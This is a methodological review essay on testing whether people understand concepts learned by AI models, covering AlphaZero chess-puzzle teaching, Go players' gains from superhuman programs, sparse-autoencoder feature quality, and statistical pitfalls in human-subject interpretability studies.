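The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

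| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 points |

The last denominator is probably a misprint for 16, since 7 of 16 fits both the rise of 6 points and the 38% and 44% that Schut and colleagues gave in the preprint. With that correction, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Each player saw 24 or 32 different puzzles. The published totals of 36 to 48 apparently count the first set twice, because the players saw it again with solutions.

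All four players improved, but the first player gave five of the eleven additional correct answers. The other three together went from 13 to 19 correct out of 40, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small. The least variable set of changes that fits these figures has five concepts rising by 2 puzzles, three rising by 1, three unchanged and two falling by 1. Its standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error is at least

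1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. This excludes zero, but it is the most favourable case, and less even changes could produce an interval that includes zero. The players probably did better in the third phase, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Whether the lesson taught the concepts

The experiment had two parts of a sound teaching test, a pretest and new test items, but the paper reports no untaught group, delayed test or transfer task. Puzzles were assigned to the phases at random, so neither phase was easier by design, but the two sets may still have differed in difficulty, especially with only four puzzles per concept in each. Schut and colleagues list varying difficulty among the factors that may have influenced the results.

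A larger sample would reduce the effect of uneven difficulty, but not the effect of practice. By the third phase, the players had spent hours on this kind of puzzle and had seen what sort of move counts as correct. AlphaZero's solutions often go against the usual principles of chess. In one position, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. A player who sees a dozen such solutions may learn to distrust the natural move. This habit could raise the player's score on every concept even if the player had learned none of them.

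Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level are less easily influenced than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. However, the first grandmaster solved none of the twelve puzzles before the lesson, so this habit was evidently not enough to solve them. The lesson may have shown him what kind of surprising move to look for, which could be a matter of AlphaZero's general style or a specific concept.

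The experiment with networks controlled for general learning by teaching a student with random positions, but the experiment with people had no such control. Researchers could add one without recruiting more players. Each player could take puzzles on four concepts, study the solutions for only two, and then take new puzzles on all four. Practice and a general preference for AlphaZero's style should improve scores on all four concepts about equally, while learning a concept should mainly improve scores on the two the player studied. Some of the new puzzles should have an ordinary move as the answer, so that a player who always avoids the natural move loses points.

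### Acting on an idea without stating it

In one of the puzzles, White wants to put a bishop on e3. The grandmaster moved it there directly, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still stand better. White would be lost after that trade if the pawn were not on h6.

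In a second, quite different puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's king. The player who studied this concept improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept shared by the two puzzles as the use of tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that exactly what the puzzles have in common may not be clear, and their description would fit a great many good chess plans. They also measured how the concept relates to known ones, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A chess player commenting on the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* complained that the article never explains what the shared concept is. The blogger replied that it is a kind of mixture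 of easier concepts.

The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts at every stage, but the published comments are about particular moves. One player explained what the quiet queen move prevents and prepares, and called the pawn sacrifice "not natural", so he could explain AlphaZero's plan in that position after seeing it. No published result shows that a player could say what the puzzles in a set had in common, or sort unlabelled puzzles by concept.

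If Paulo and Belrose are right that an intelligible unit needn't have a short description, the lack of one doesn't prove that the players failed to learn. Strong players recognise many patterns they would struggle to define. But a description would have provided a way to check what the players had learned. Without one, the evidence has to come from correct moves, and there were at most four test puzzles per concept. A sorting task would help, because it requires players to recognise what the puzzles share without describing it.

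### The limits of the method and the chances of repeating it

Schut and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in a layer, and it looks for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may combine several. The players also had limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why a tempting alternative fails.

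All the puzzles from the experiment are public, so other researchers could repeat the lesson with new players and add a group that isn't taught. Repeating the search for concepts would be harder, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Researchers could use Lc0, an open-source reimplementation, instead, but its concepts might differ. The players' individual answers are also private, so nobody outside the project can check whether their mistakes changed after the lesson.

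Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn concepts beyond it. A test with ordinary grandmasters would show whether this is true. If they could learn the concepts too, a properly controlled experiment would be far more practical, because they are much easier to recruit.

### What changed in human Go

Go players have studied with superhuman programs on a much larger scale. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that seemed to violate long-standing traditions, and comparable programs became available to the public in 2017. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes these programs as ubiquitous in serious study.

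*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. If the program's move gives a 52% chance and the human's gives 49%, the human decision falls short by 3 percentage points. The paper found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that were new to the recorded games, and this novelty was associated with better decisions.

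A change over time doesn't show that the programs caused it. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how AI has affected elite chess players, cites two studies of Go with stronger evidence. In one, the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year. The gain levelled off at about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. In the other study, players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This comparison is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although military service may also leave less time for practice.

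However, players may have improved by memorising the programs' moves. Every game of Go starts on an empty board, so a professional can prepare long opening sequences and reproduce them. Shin and colleagues' measure would give a memorised move the top score, because the judge is a superhuman program that would probably have chosen the same move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, and raises the hypothesis that people copy them. Even a move that is new to the records of human games may be copied from a program's analysis.

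Moves later in the game, in positions the player could not have prepared, are more informative. If people have acquired general ideas from the programs, their decisions should improve there too, but if they have mainly memorised openings, the improvement should fade soon after the last prepared move.

The chess experiment controls better for memorisation, because the players had to answer in positions they had not studied. Its puzzles could test understanding even more directly. In the first puzzle above, the queen sacrifice works only if Black's pawn is on h6. Researchers could show players the position just before the sacrifice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on its original square. A player who has only learned that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen would do so in both positions, but one who understands the plan would see that the sacrifice loses in the second.

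## Why a concept scores low, and how much of a model the scores cover

One of the four grandmasters solved none of his puzzles until he had studied AlphaZero's solutions. If Schut and colleagues had tested him only once, they might have concluded that AlphaZero's concepts were beyond him. A score can also be low because the researchers extracted the wrong unit, or because the explanation conveyed it badly. Each cause has a different remedy, so researchers need experiments that distinguish them.

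### Changing one thing at a time

Neuron A in the two-neuron layer responds to both recipes and broken promises. Suppose volunteers see nine texts that activate it and score 60% in a forced choice. A researcher could check whether the neuron is the wrong unit by repeating the same task with the broken-promise feature and the same number of examples. The feature should matter as much to the model's output as the neuron does. Otherwise, the researcher may have chosen a unit that is easier to understand but that the model doesn't use.

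To test the explanation, the researcher keeps neuron A and the test texts the same and adds the description "recipes, or broken promises". Borowski and colleagues ran this type of experiment when they compared photographs with synthetic images for the same units. To test whether people can learn the concept, the researcher keeps the neuron and the explanation the same, and has the volunteers practise on a few hundred texts with feedback before testing them on new ones. A comparison group should practise on a different neuron, since people may just get better at this kind of test.

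For neuron A, all three changes would probably raise the score. A volunteer who knows that the neuron responds to "recipes, or broken promises" can sort texts well, and most people can memorise an arbitrary category, as the students did with Type VI. So an improvement after one change doesn't rule out the other causes. To see how the causes combine, researchers would have to test all eight combinations of old or new unit, old or new explanation, and training or no training. None of the experiments described so far does this.

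### Neurons against dictionary features

The best human evidence on the choice of unit comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They compared neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with features from non-negative matrix factorisation. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most and factorised the layer's activations on them into ten directions. They then paired the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

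They recruited 481 people to do the forced choice between two photographs, for either the neurons or their partners. In the second and third experiments, the weakly activating photographs came from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories, so that people couldn't rely on matching the kind of object.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
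| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points. In the second experiment, people who saw the dictionary features made 37% fewer errors. Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the classifier's output was to each unit. By this measure, the dictionary features mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so people did not do better merely because the dictionary features were less important.

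The choice of unit also affected how VGG16 and ResNet50 compared. People did about equally well on both networks' neurons, but 3.6 points better on ResNet50's dictionary features than on VGG16's. ResNet50's features were spread over more neurons, so testing single neurons may have put ResNet50 at a greater disadvantage.

The experiment shows that there is usually a clearer direction close to a neuron. It doesn't show that people would score 85% on a dictionary for the whole layer, because nobody tested the other nine directions. The researchers also looked through their items and concluded that matching the categories had only partly removed the shortcut. After the correction for guessing, people still didn't know the answer to about 30% of the ResNet50 items, so changing the unit evidently wasn't enough to make those items clear.

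### When the dictionary has the wrong units

A sparse autoencoder can also extract the wrong units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, even if the model uses the general category. Concepts can also merge, so that one latent stands for "red triangle" and none stands for "red" or "triangle". A wrong unit doesn't always get a low score, because people would find a latent like the one for commas easy to understand.

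Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right units either. Suppose a layer's activation always points along one direction, v, and varies only in its size, a. An autoencoder could use v itself as a feature. But it could also use two directions, d₁ and d₂, that lie 80° from v on opposite sides:

a·v ≈ 2.9a·d₁ + 2.9a·d₂

The sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect even though neither feature resembles v. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct such an activation without error. The proof applies to autoencoders that limit the number of active features. A penalty on the features' total activation, as in the version by Bricken and colleagues, would favour v, because the two features' activations add up to 5.8a instead of a.

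*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three types reproduced about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features, and one of these found only three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features, but only 43% in more realistic data where some features were more common than others. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so when people fail to understand a latent, good reconstruction doesn't rule out the possibility that the latent is the wrong unit.

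### Features that may be "superhuman"

Colin and colleagues (2026) suggest that foundation models may score lower because they have "superhuman" features. The same uncertainty applies here, because the experiment did not vary the explanation, the amount of training, or the type of autoencoder.

The researchers checked whether the autoencoders found the same features when training started from different random numbers. About half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match in a second autoencoder, compared with 80% for ViT-B. When the researchers dropped the features without a match, no model's localizability changed by more than 0.033 and both supervised models stayed ahead, so unstable features don't explain the gap. But two autoencoders of the same type may both split the same category or merge the same two concepts, so a stable feature could still fail to match a single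 whole concept.

A concept may also score low because of how it was explained. People saw only images and heatmaps, but for a feature that responds to outdoor scenes, the words "outdoor scene" might have conveyed the concept immediately. We would expect the strong correlation between locality and people's scores if heatmaps conveyed diffuse features badly.

The subjects also had only six practice trials and no training on any particular feature, so their scores are weak evidence about what they could learn with an afternoon of practice.

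A fairer test of the "superhuman" interpretation would compare the lowest-scoring foundation-model features with supervised features that scored equally low. Researchers would extract both sets again with another method, add written descriptions and train people for several hours. The interpretation would gain support if only the foundation-model features remained hard to understand. The interpretation also implies that these features let a model do something people can't. To test this, researchers could remove a feature and see whether the model begins to fail on pictures that people also get wrong.

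### Eighty percent of the features, forty percent of the effect

Even if people understand most features, they may understand little of what the model does. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 1,000 features, and people understand 800 of them. A researcher removes one feature at a time, measures how much the model's output changes, and finds that the 800 account for 40% of the total change.

The 80% is the chance that people will understand a feature picked at random from the dictionary, so it is the relevant figure for judging whether the method finds clear features. The 40% is the share of the features' effect on the output that people can account for, which matters more for explaining the model's behaviour. The 200 features that people don't understand have an average effect of 0.3% each, six times the average for the other features.

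The 40% still leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to represent. Let eᵢ be the effect of removing feature i, let uᵢ be 1 if people understand the feature and 0 if they don't, and let r be the effect of the part that no feature represents. Then

coverage = Σ uᵢeᵢ / (Σ eᵢ + r)

If the features account for 70% of the layer's effect, people understand 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of that effect. This calculation assumes that the features' effects add up, which may not be true. If two features do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, but removing both changes a lot.

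An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A feature that makes a model recommend a dangerous dose of a drug may be active in one text out of a million and add almost nothing to the total effect. A researcher worried about such advice should calculate coverage for that kind of output alone.

Researchers can estimate the share of features that people understand, the 80%, by testing people on features drawn at random. They can estimate how much of the total effect comes from those features, the 40%, by drawing features in proportion to their effect. Colin and colleagues (2026) moved toward the second method by choosing the three features that contributed most to each decision, though three features may account for only a small part of it.

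Zhang and Wang measured how much the difference matters, using a feature's share of the total activation as a proxy for its effect on the output. In more than 600 sparse autoencoders, each with at least 4,000 features, the ten most frequently active features carried a median of 7.8% of the activation. A language model read each feature's explanation and ranked three texts by how strongly it expected each to activate the feature. It got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing.

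On these figures, the plain average over all features is about 63.5%. Even if the top quarter carried all the activation, the weighted average would be only 1.7 points lower. The gap was larger for some types of autoencoder, but none came close to the imaginary case above. But a feature with a small activation can have a large effect on the output, so weighting features by their effect might give a different result.

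### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The term r in the formula is not zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reproduce in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of this error, so the error is not purely random noise.

The other half, which is unpredictable, is a bigger problem for coverage. As the dictionaries grew, it stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of active features was similar. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each half, and the features from the unpredictable half scored lower on an automated measure of interpretability. Both halves worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable half does affect the output. Larger autoencoders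 also failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that some texts will remain poorly covered even if researchers keep enlarging the dictionary.

It is less clear what the error consists of. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities. The error may include structure that doesn't suit a sparse dictionary and mistakes in fitting one.

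### Replacing activations with predictions

If people understood all of a layer's features, they could predict the features' activations, and the model should work about as well with the predictions as with the real activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with a language model making the predictions. They trained a transcoder on the feedforward part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a network from that part's input.

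Before any explanations were used, inserting the transcoder made Pythia about as bad at predicting the next token as an earlier version trained on only 25% of the data. This loss therefore reflects only what the transcoder fails to represent.

Paulo and Belrose then had Llama 3 8B read a one-sentence explanation of each of the 32,768 latents and predict from 0 to 10 how active the latent would be at the end of a text. They adjusted the predictions to roughly match how often and how strongly each latent is really active. Then they kept the 32 highest and ran the rest of Pythia with those. They did this for 10,000 texts, which took about 327 million predictions.

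With every latent replaced by its prediction, Pythia performed like a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the feedforward part's whole output to zero hurt performance about as much, so the predictions preserved almost nothing of its contribution. Replacing only some of the latents, starting with those that had the best detection scores, was barely better than treating them as inactive. Replacing randomly chosen ones was worse. An autoencoder on the same layer gave similar results.

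The main problem was false alarms. On average, the predictor recognised only about 80% of the cases in which a latent was inactive. Only 32 latents are active at a time, so it would wrongly switch on

0.20 × (32,768 − 32) ≈ 6,500

latents for every text. Even at 99%, there would be about 330 false alarms, ten times the number of latents that should be active. The adjustment removed many of them, but it also switched off many latents that should have been active.

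A detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts hides this problem. A judge who classifies 80% of each kind correctly scores 80%, but in the replacement test the same judge would correctly switch on about 26 latents along with the 6,500 wrong ones. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that someone understands a layer well enough to reproduce what it does.

Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that lack detail. But they used only one predictor, Llama 3 8B, and a stronger model might predict more accurately from the same explanations. The adjustment also caused part of the damage, because it relied on a limited sample of predictions. With a more accurate adjustment, the rewritten model did better than the one with the output set to zero.

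People can't make 327 million predictions, but they could take part in a smaller version of this test. A volunteer could study ten latents and predict their activations on a few hundred texts, while the model keeps the real activations of all the others. Researchers should choose the texts so that about half activate at least one of the ten, since a typical latent is active on only one token in a thousand. They could then compare the damage from the volunteer's predictions with the damage from setting the ten latents to zero. The difference would show how much of the latents' effect on the output the volunteer can reproduce.

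## Sources of error common to all human-subject tests

In the small replacement test, the score would depend on the volunteers as well as on the latents. This is true of every test with human subjects, and some errors can affect any such test.

### Felt and measured understanding

Asking people whether they understand a unit is easier than testing them, but it can give a different result. Colin and colleagues (2026) did both, and people were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest localizability. Across the six vision transformers, the correlation between confidence and localizability, calculated from the published figures, is 0.04.

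The confidence ratings come from the describing task and the localizability scores from the clicking task, so comparing them doesn't show that people misjudged their own clicks. Within the describing task, confidence correlated at 0.34 with plausibility and at 0.30 with agreement, apparently across individual features. Confidence therefore predicts both scores only weakly, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in each.

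Participants' confidence ratings can help explain a low score. Colin and colleagues read low agreement with low confidence as a sign that a feature is ambiguous, and low plausibility with high confidence as a sign that people misread it. For example, someone might misread a feature that responds to a stingray's eyes by writing "stingray" and rating her confidence as 5 out of 5.

People also overrate their understanding of everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's classic experiment (2002). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding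 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found this "illusion of explanatory depth" in experts as well as novices.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce that behaviour. Similarly, someone who has read that a unit responds to broken promises may feel that she understands it until she has to predict its activations and finds she doesn't know which word it responds to. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave explanations of an AI model to 40 people in a moderated study and 107 crowdworkers, whose sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. People are therefore likely to rate their understanding higher before a test than after it.

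### Placebo explanations and other controls

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no new information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebos with 189 people who were learning to judge when someone should claim a US Social Security pension to receive the most money. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. A third also read a real explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read a placebo, for example that claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run. The rest read no explanation. Everyone then decided ten new cases without help.

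The average error was 2.52 years for people given real explanations, 3.05 for those given placebos and 2.87 for those given none. Errors were significantly smaller with real explanations than with placebos (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller than with no explanations (p = 0.07), although people given real explanations earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either other group. People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or placebos, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

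The choice of control also affects the apparent benefit of explanations. Real explanations reduced the error by 0.53 years compared with placebos, but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. A study needs both comparisons, because a placebo may waste people's time or distract them.

Few studies include a placebo condition. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) searched a large computing library for work on placebo effects and found 27 publications, only four of which compared a sham system with a working one. Placebos are also useful when the subjects are language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two models were right 47.9% of the time with real explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 45.0% with none, and the differences were not significant. But the group without explanations had only 120 answers, so the experiment could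 have missed a modest benefit.

In tests of learned concepts, researchers can also use shuffled explanations as a baseline, as Chen did with language-model judges. But a wrong explanation can mislead people and make them score lower than they would with no explanation, which makes the right one look more helpful than it is. Shymanski and colleagues consider false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline for this type of study.

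Random units are another possible control. The researcher picks an arbitrary direction in the layer, finds the texts that activate it most and explains it the same way as the real units. People may do fairly well on such a unit because similar texts tend to have similar activations. Their score shows how much of the result for the real units would come from the procedure alone. Heap and colleagues' latents from random networks serve as this kind of control for language-model judges.

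### Simplified tasks and real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a simplified task predicts how people behave in a real one. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was correct on 75% of the plates. It explained its answer with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

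In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the plates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who preferred the similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Trust from 1 to 5, similar plates | 3.55 | 3.44 |
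| Trust from 1 to 5, ingredients | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The simplified task wrongly predicted which explanation people would prefer, and its results did not show that similar plates would help them catch the AI's mistakes. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but made more errors with them when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task.

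Buçinca and colleagues think the simplified task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. They had 11 people think aloud during the real task, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as people did in the simplified task. Perhaps talking made them pay more attention, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

In the real task, people were right 74% of the time when they saw explanations, 68% when they saw only recommendations, and 46% without the AI. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 75% of the time. A gain from explanations therefore doesn't mean that people and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

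The study covers only one kind of decision with an invented AI, and the real task paid $5 while the simplified task paid $2. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Nearly all tests of learned concepts resemble the simplified task, because they direct the subject's attention to the unit. A moderator with a queue of messages to clear may not look at a feature's explanation, even if she could use it well in a test.

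### Who takes the test and who remains in the sample

The subjects in these experiments range from the researchers themselves to crowdworkers who earn a few dollars for about ten minutes' work. Paulo and Belrose judged their own intruder items, so their 65% measures how well informed and motivated people can do, while a crowdworker's score measures how well a newcomer does on a first attempt. In Oikarinen and colleagues' trials, researchers agreed with one another far more than crowdworkers did, perhaps because they took more care or interpreted the labels the same way. Experts are useful when the concept requires their knowledge, as with protein features, but knowing how networks work gave Borowski and colleagues' subjects no advantage in choosing images.

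Researchers then remove people who seem careless. Buçinca and colleagues asked what colour the sky is and excluded 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of 113 from the other. That question has little connection with the skill under test. Colin and colleagues (2026) required people to answer four attention checks correctly, finish in a normal time, and pass at least four of six practice trials of the task itself.

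A rule based on practice trials can raise the average score by itself. Suppose half of the volunteers are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time, so the average is 70%. The chance of passing at least four of six practice trials is 98% for the first half and 34% for the second. Among those who pass, the average is

(0.98 × 90% + 0.34 × 50%) / (0.98 + 0.34) ≈ 80%

The higher figure fairly describes people who learn the task quickly, but not everyone who volunteers. Comparisons between models are safer, as long as the same rule applies to all of them.

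Exclusion rates can also differ between conditions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) excluded people who quit or clicked too fast. This removed 39 of 200 people from an experiment with 48 answer options on every trial, but only 5 of 200 from one with two options. The people who remain in a tedious condition may be more patient than those in an easy one. Zhou and Firestone checked that their results stayed significant even with no one excluded, which is a good way to address the problem.

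### Many answers from few people

Suppose 20 people each answer 50 questions, for a total of 1,000 answers. If one of them has misunderstood the instructions, all 50 of her answers suffer. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers from the same person, m the number of answers per person and σ² the variance of a single answer. The variance of one person's average is then

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

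The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It equals 1 if the answers are independent. Dividing the total number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would carry as much information. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 169 independent ones.

| 1,000 answers from | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
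|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50 answers each | 1,000 | 290 | 169 | 64 |
| 200 people, 5 answers each | 1,000 | 833 | 714 | 455 |

If 70% of the answers are right, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for 1,000 independent answers. It rises to 6.9 points if 20 people give 50 answers each and the correlation between answers from the same person (ρ) is 0.1.

Published analyses sometimes ignore the correlation between one person's answers (ρ). Buçinca and colleagues treated 24 answers from each of 102 people as 2,448 independent observations when comparing groups. The benefit of the AI's recommendations was large enough to remain significant even if each person's answers were perfectly correlated. But the benefit of adding explanations (74% instead of 68%, p = 0.02) would lose significance if ρ were above about 0.015.

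Colin and colleagues' control experiment on elimination has the same weakness. For ViT-B/32, 46 people gave 1,840 answers and were right 53.6% of the time, with a published confidence interval of 51.3% to 55.9%. With ρ above about 0.04, the interval would include 50%, so it is uncertain whether people beat chance on this model. For ResNet-50, people were right 60.0% of the time, and the interval would exclude 50% even with a much higher ρ. Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing one average per person, or by using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between units.

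### Many units or many trials

Answers about the same unit also resemble one another, so researchers have to decide how many units to spread the answers across. Suppose the average accuracy is 80%, and units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. If 1,000 otherwise independent answers cover 20 units, the standard error of the model's average is about 3.6 points. If they cover 1,000 units with one answer each, it falls to 1.3 points. The second design is better for comparing models, though not for judging single units.

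Colin and colleagues chose many features and few trials after a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller sets from the 80, and the averages for sets of 60 had a standard deviation of only about 0.006. But the published figures fit draws without replacement, in which any 60 of the 80 neurons will have nearly the same average as all 80. As an estimate for all of DINOv2's neurons, an average over 60 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the averages are less precise than the pilot suggests. Testing many features was still the right choice for comparing models.

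Picking the most striking units creates a different error. A high score usually reflects some luck as well as a clear unit, so the expected true accuracy is

average + reliability × (score − average)

If units average 65% accuracy and the test has a reliability of 0.6, a unit that scored 95% has an expected true accuracy of 83%. Researchers who retest the highest-scoring units should therefore expect lower scores.

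A correlation across models has only one data point per model, so the sample is small however many people took part. The correlation of 0.04 between confidence and localizability comes from six models. Without DINOv2, it would be 0.83, and a researcher might conclude that people know quite well which models they understand.

### How the answer options shape the result

An adversarial image is designed to make a network err. Some look to people like abstract patterns or television static, yet a network labels them "bagel" or "robin" with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could guess the network's label. In the first experiment, for each of 48 images, people chose between the network's label and the label of another image picked at random. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. When people chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the network more often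 than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can decipher such images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that 88% is the share of people who beat chance, which doesn't show by how much. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Among people who guess blindly, 26% would have two or more and 37% exactly one, so even a blindfolded group would score

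26% + 37% / 2 ≈ 45%

The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. In two versions of the experiment with 335 people altogether, nobody matched it on half of the images. People's answers were clearly but weakly related to the network's.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the answer options, showing 200 people ten of the images with four possible labels for each. Half of the people saw the network's label with three random alternatives, and the other half saw it with three chosen to fit the image's visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano, the similar alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, where guessing gives 25%. After the correction for guessing, people knew the answer for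 about 33% of the images with random alternatives and 5% with similar ones.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the objection and run an experiment in which people chose between the network's top two labels for an image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob. People still chose the first label 62% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network assigns its first label more than 99% confidence, so its second label may not be the alternative people find most tempting.

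The hand-picked rival labels have their own bias, because the researchers chose them to be tempting. In a later experiment with different images, agreement with the network's label fell below 25% when the rivals were similar to it, so people must have found some of the rivals more fitting. Neither random nor similar rivals give the true level of agreement. Random rivals test whether an image shares anything with its label, while similar ones test whether it suggests that label over others with the same colours and shapes. Only success with similar rivals would show that people see what the network relies on to tell a volcano from a table lamp.

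The choice of images also affected the results. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced the images that people had rated most like their category with those rated least like it, people's agreement with the network fell from well above chance to below chance, although the network's confidence was equal for both sets.

Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that people would probably not have named most of the images without a list of labels. They point out that the network also picks from a fixed list. But that list has 1,000 labels, including all the plausible alternatives, and the network still picks the same label with confidence. Intruder and forced-choice tests have the same weakness when the wrong options are easy to reject, so researchers should test each unit with both random and similar options and report the scores separately.

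### A checklist for reading a study

- Did people answer questions that have right answers, or did they rate their own understanding?
- What would someone score without understanding the unit, whether by guessing, by elimination, by a rule that ignores the explanation, or because the explanation gives away a class name?
- Who chose the wrong options, and how similar are they to the right one?
- Did one group work without an explanation, and another with an empty or shuffled one?
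- Who took part, and did the researchers exclude anyone for doing badly at the task itself?
- Did the researchers draw the units at random or choose clear ones?
- How many people and how many units produced the answers, and does the margin of error allow for both?
- If there is a correlation across models, does it survive the removal of any one of them?
- Does the conclusion concern the task people did, or a decision that nobody tested?
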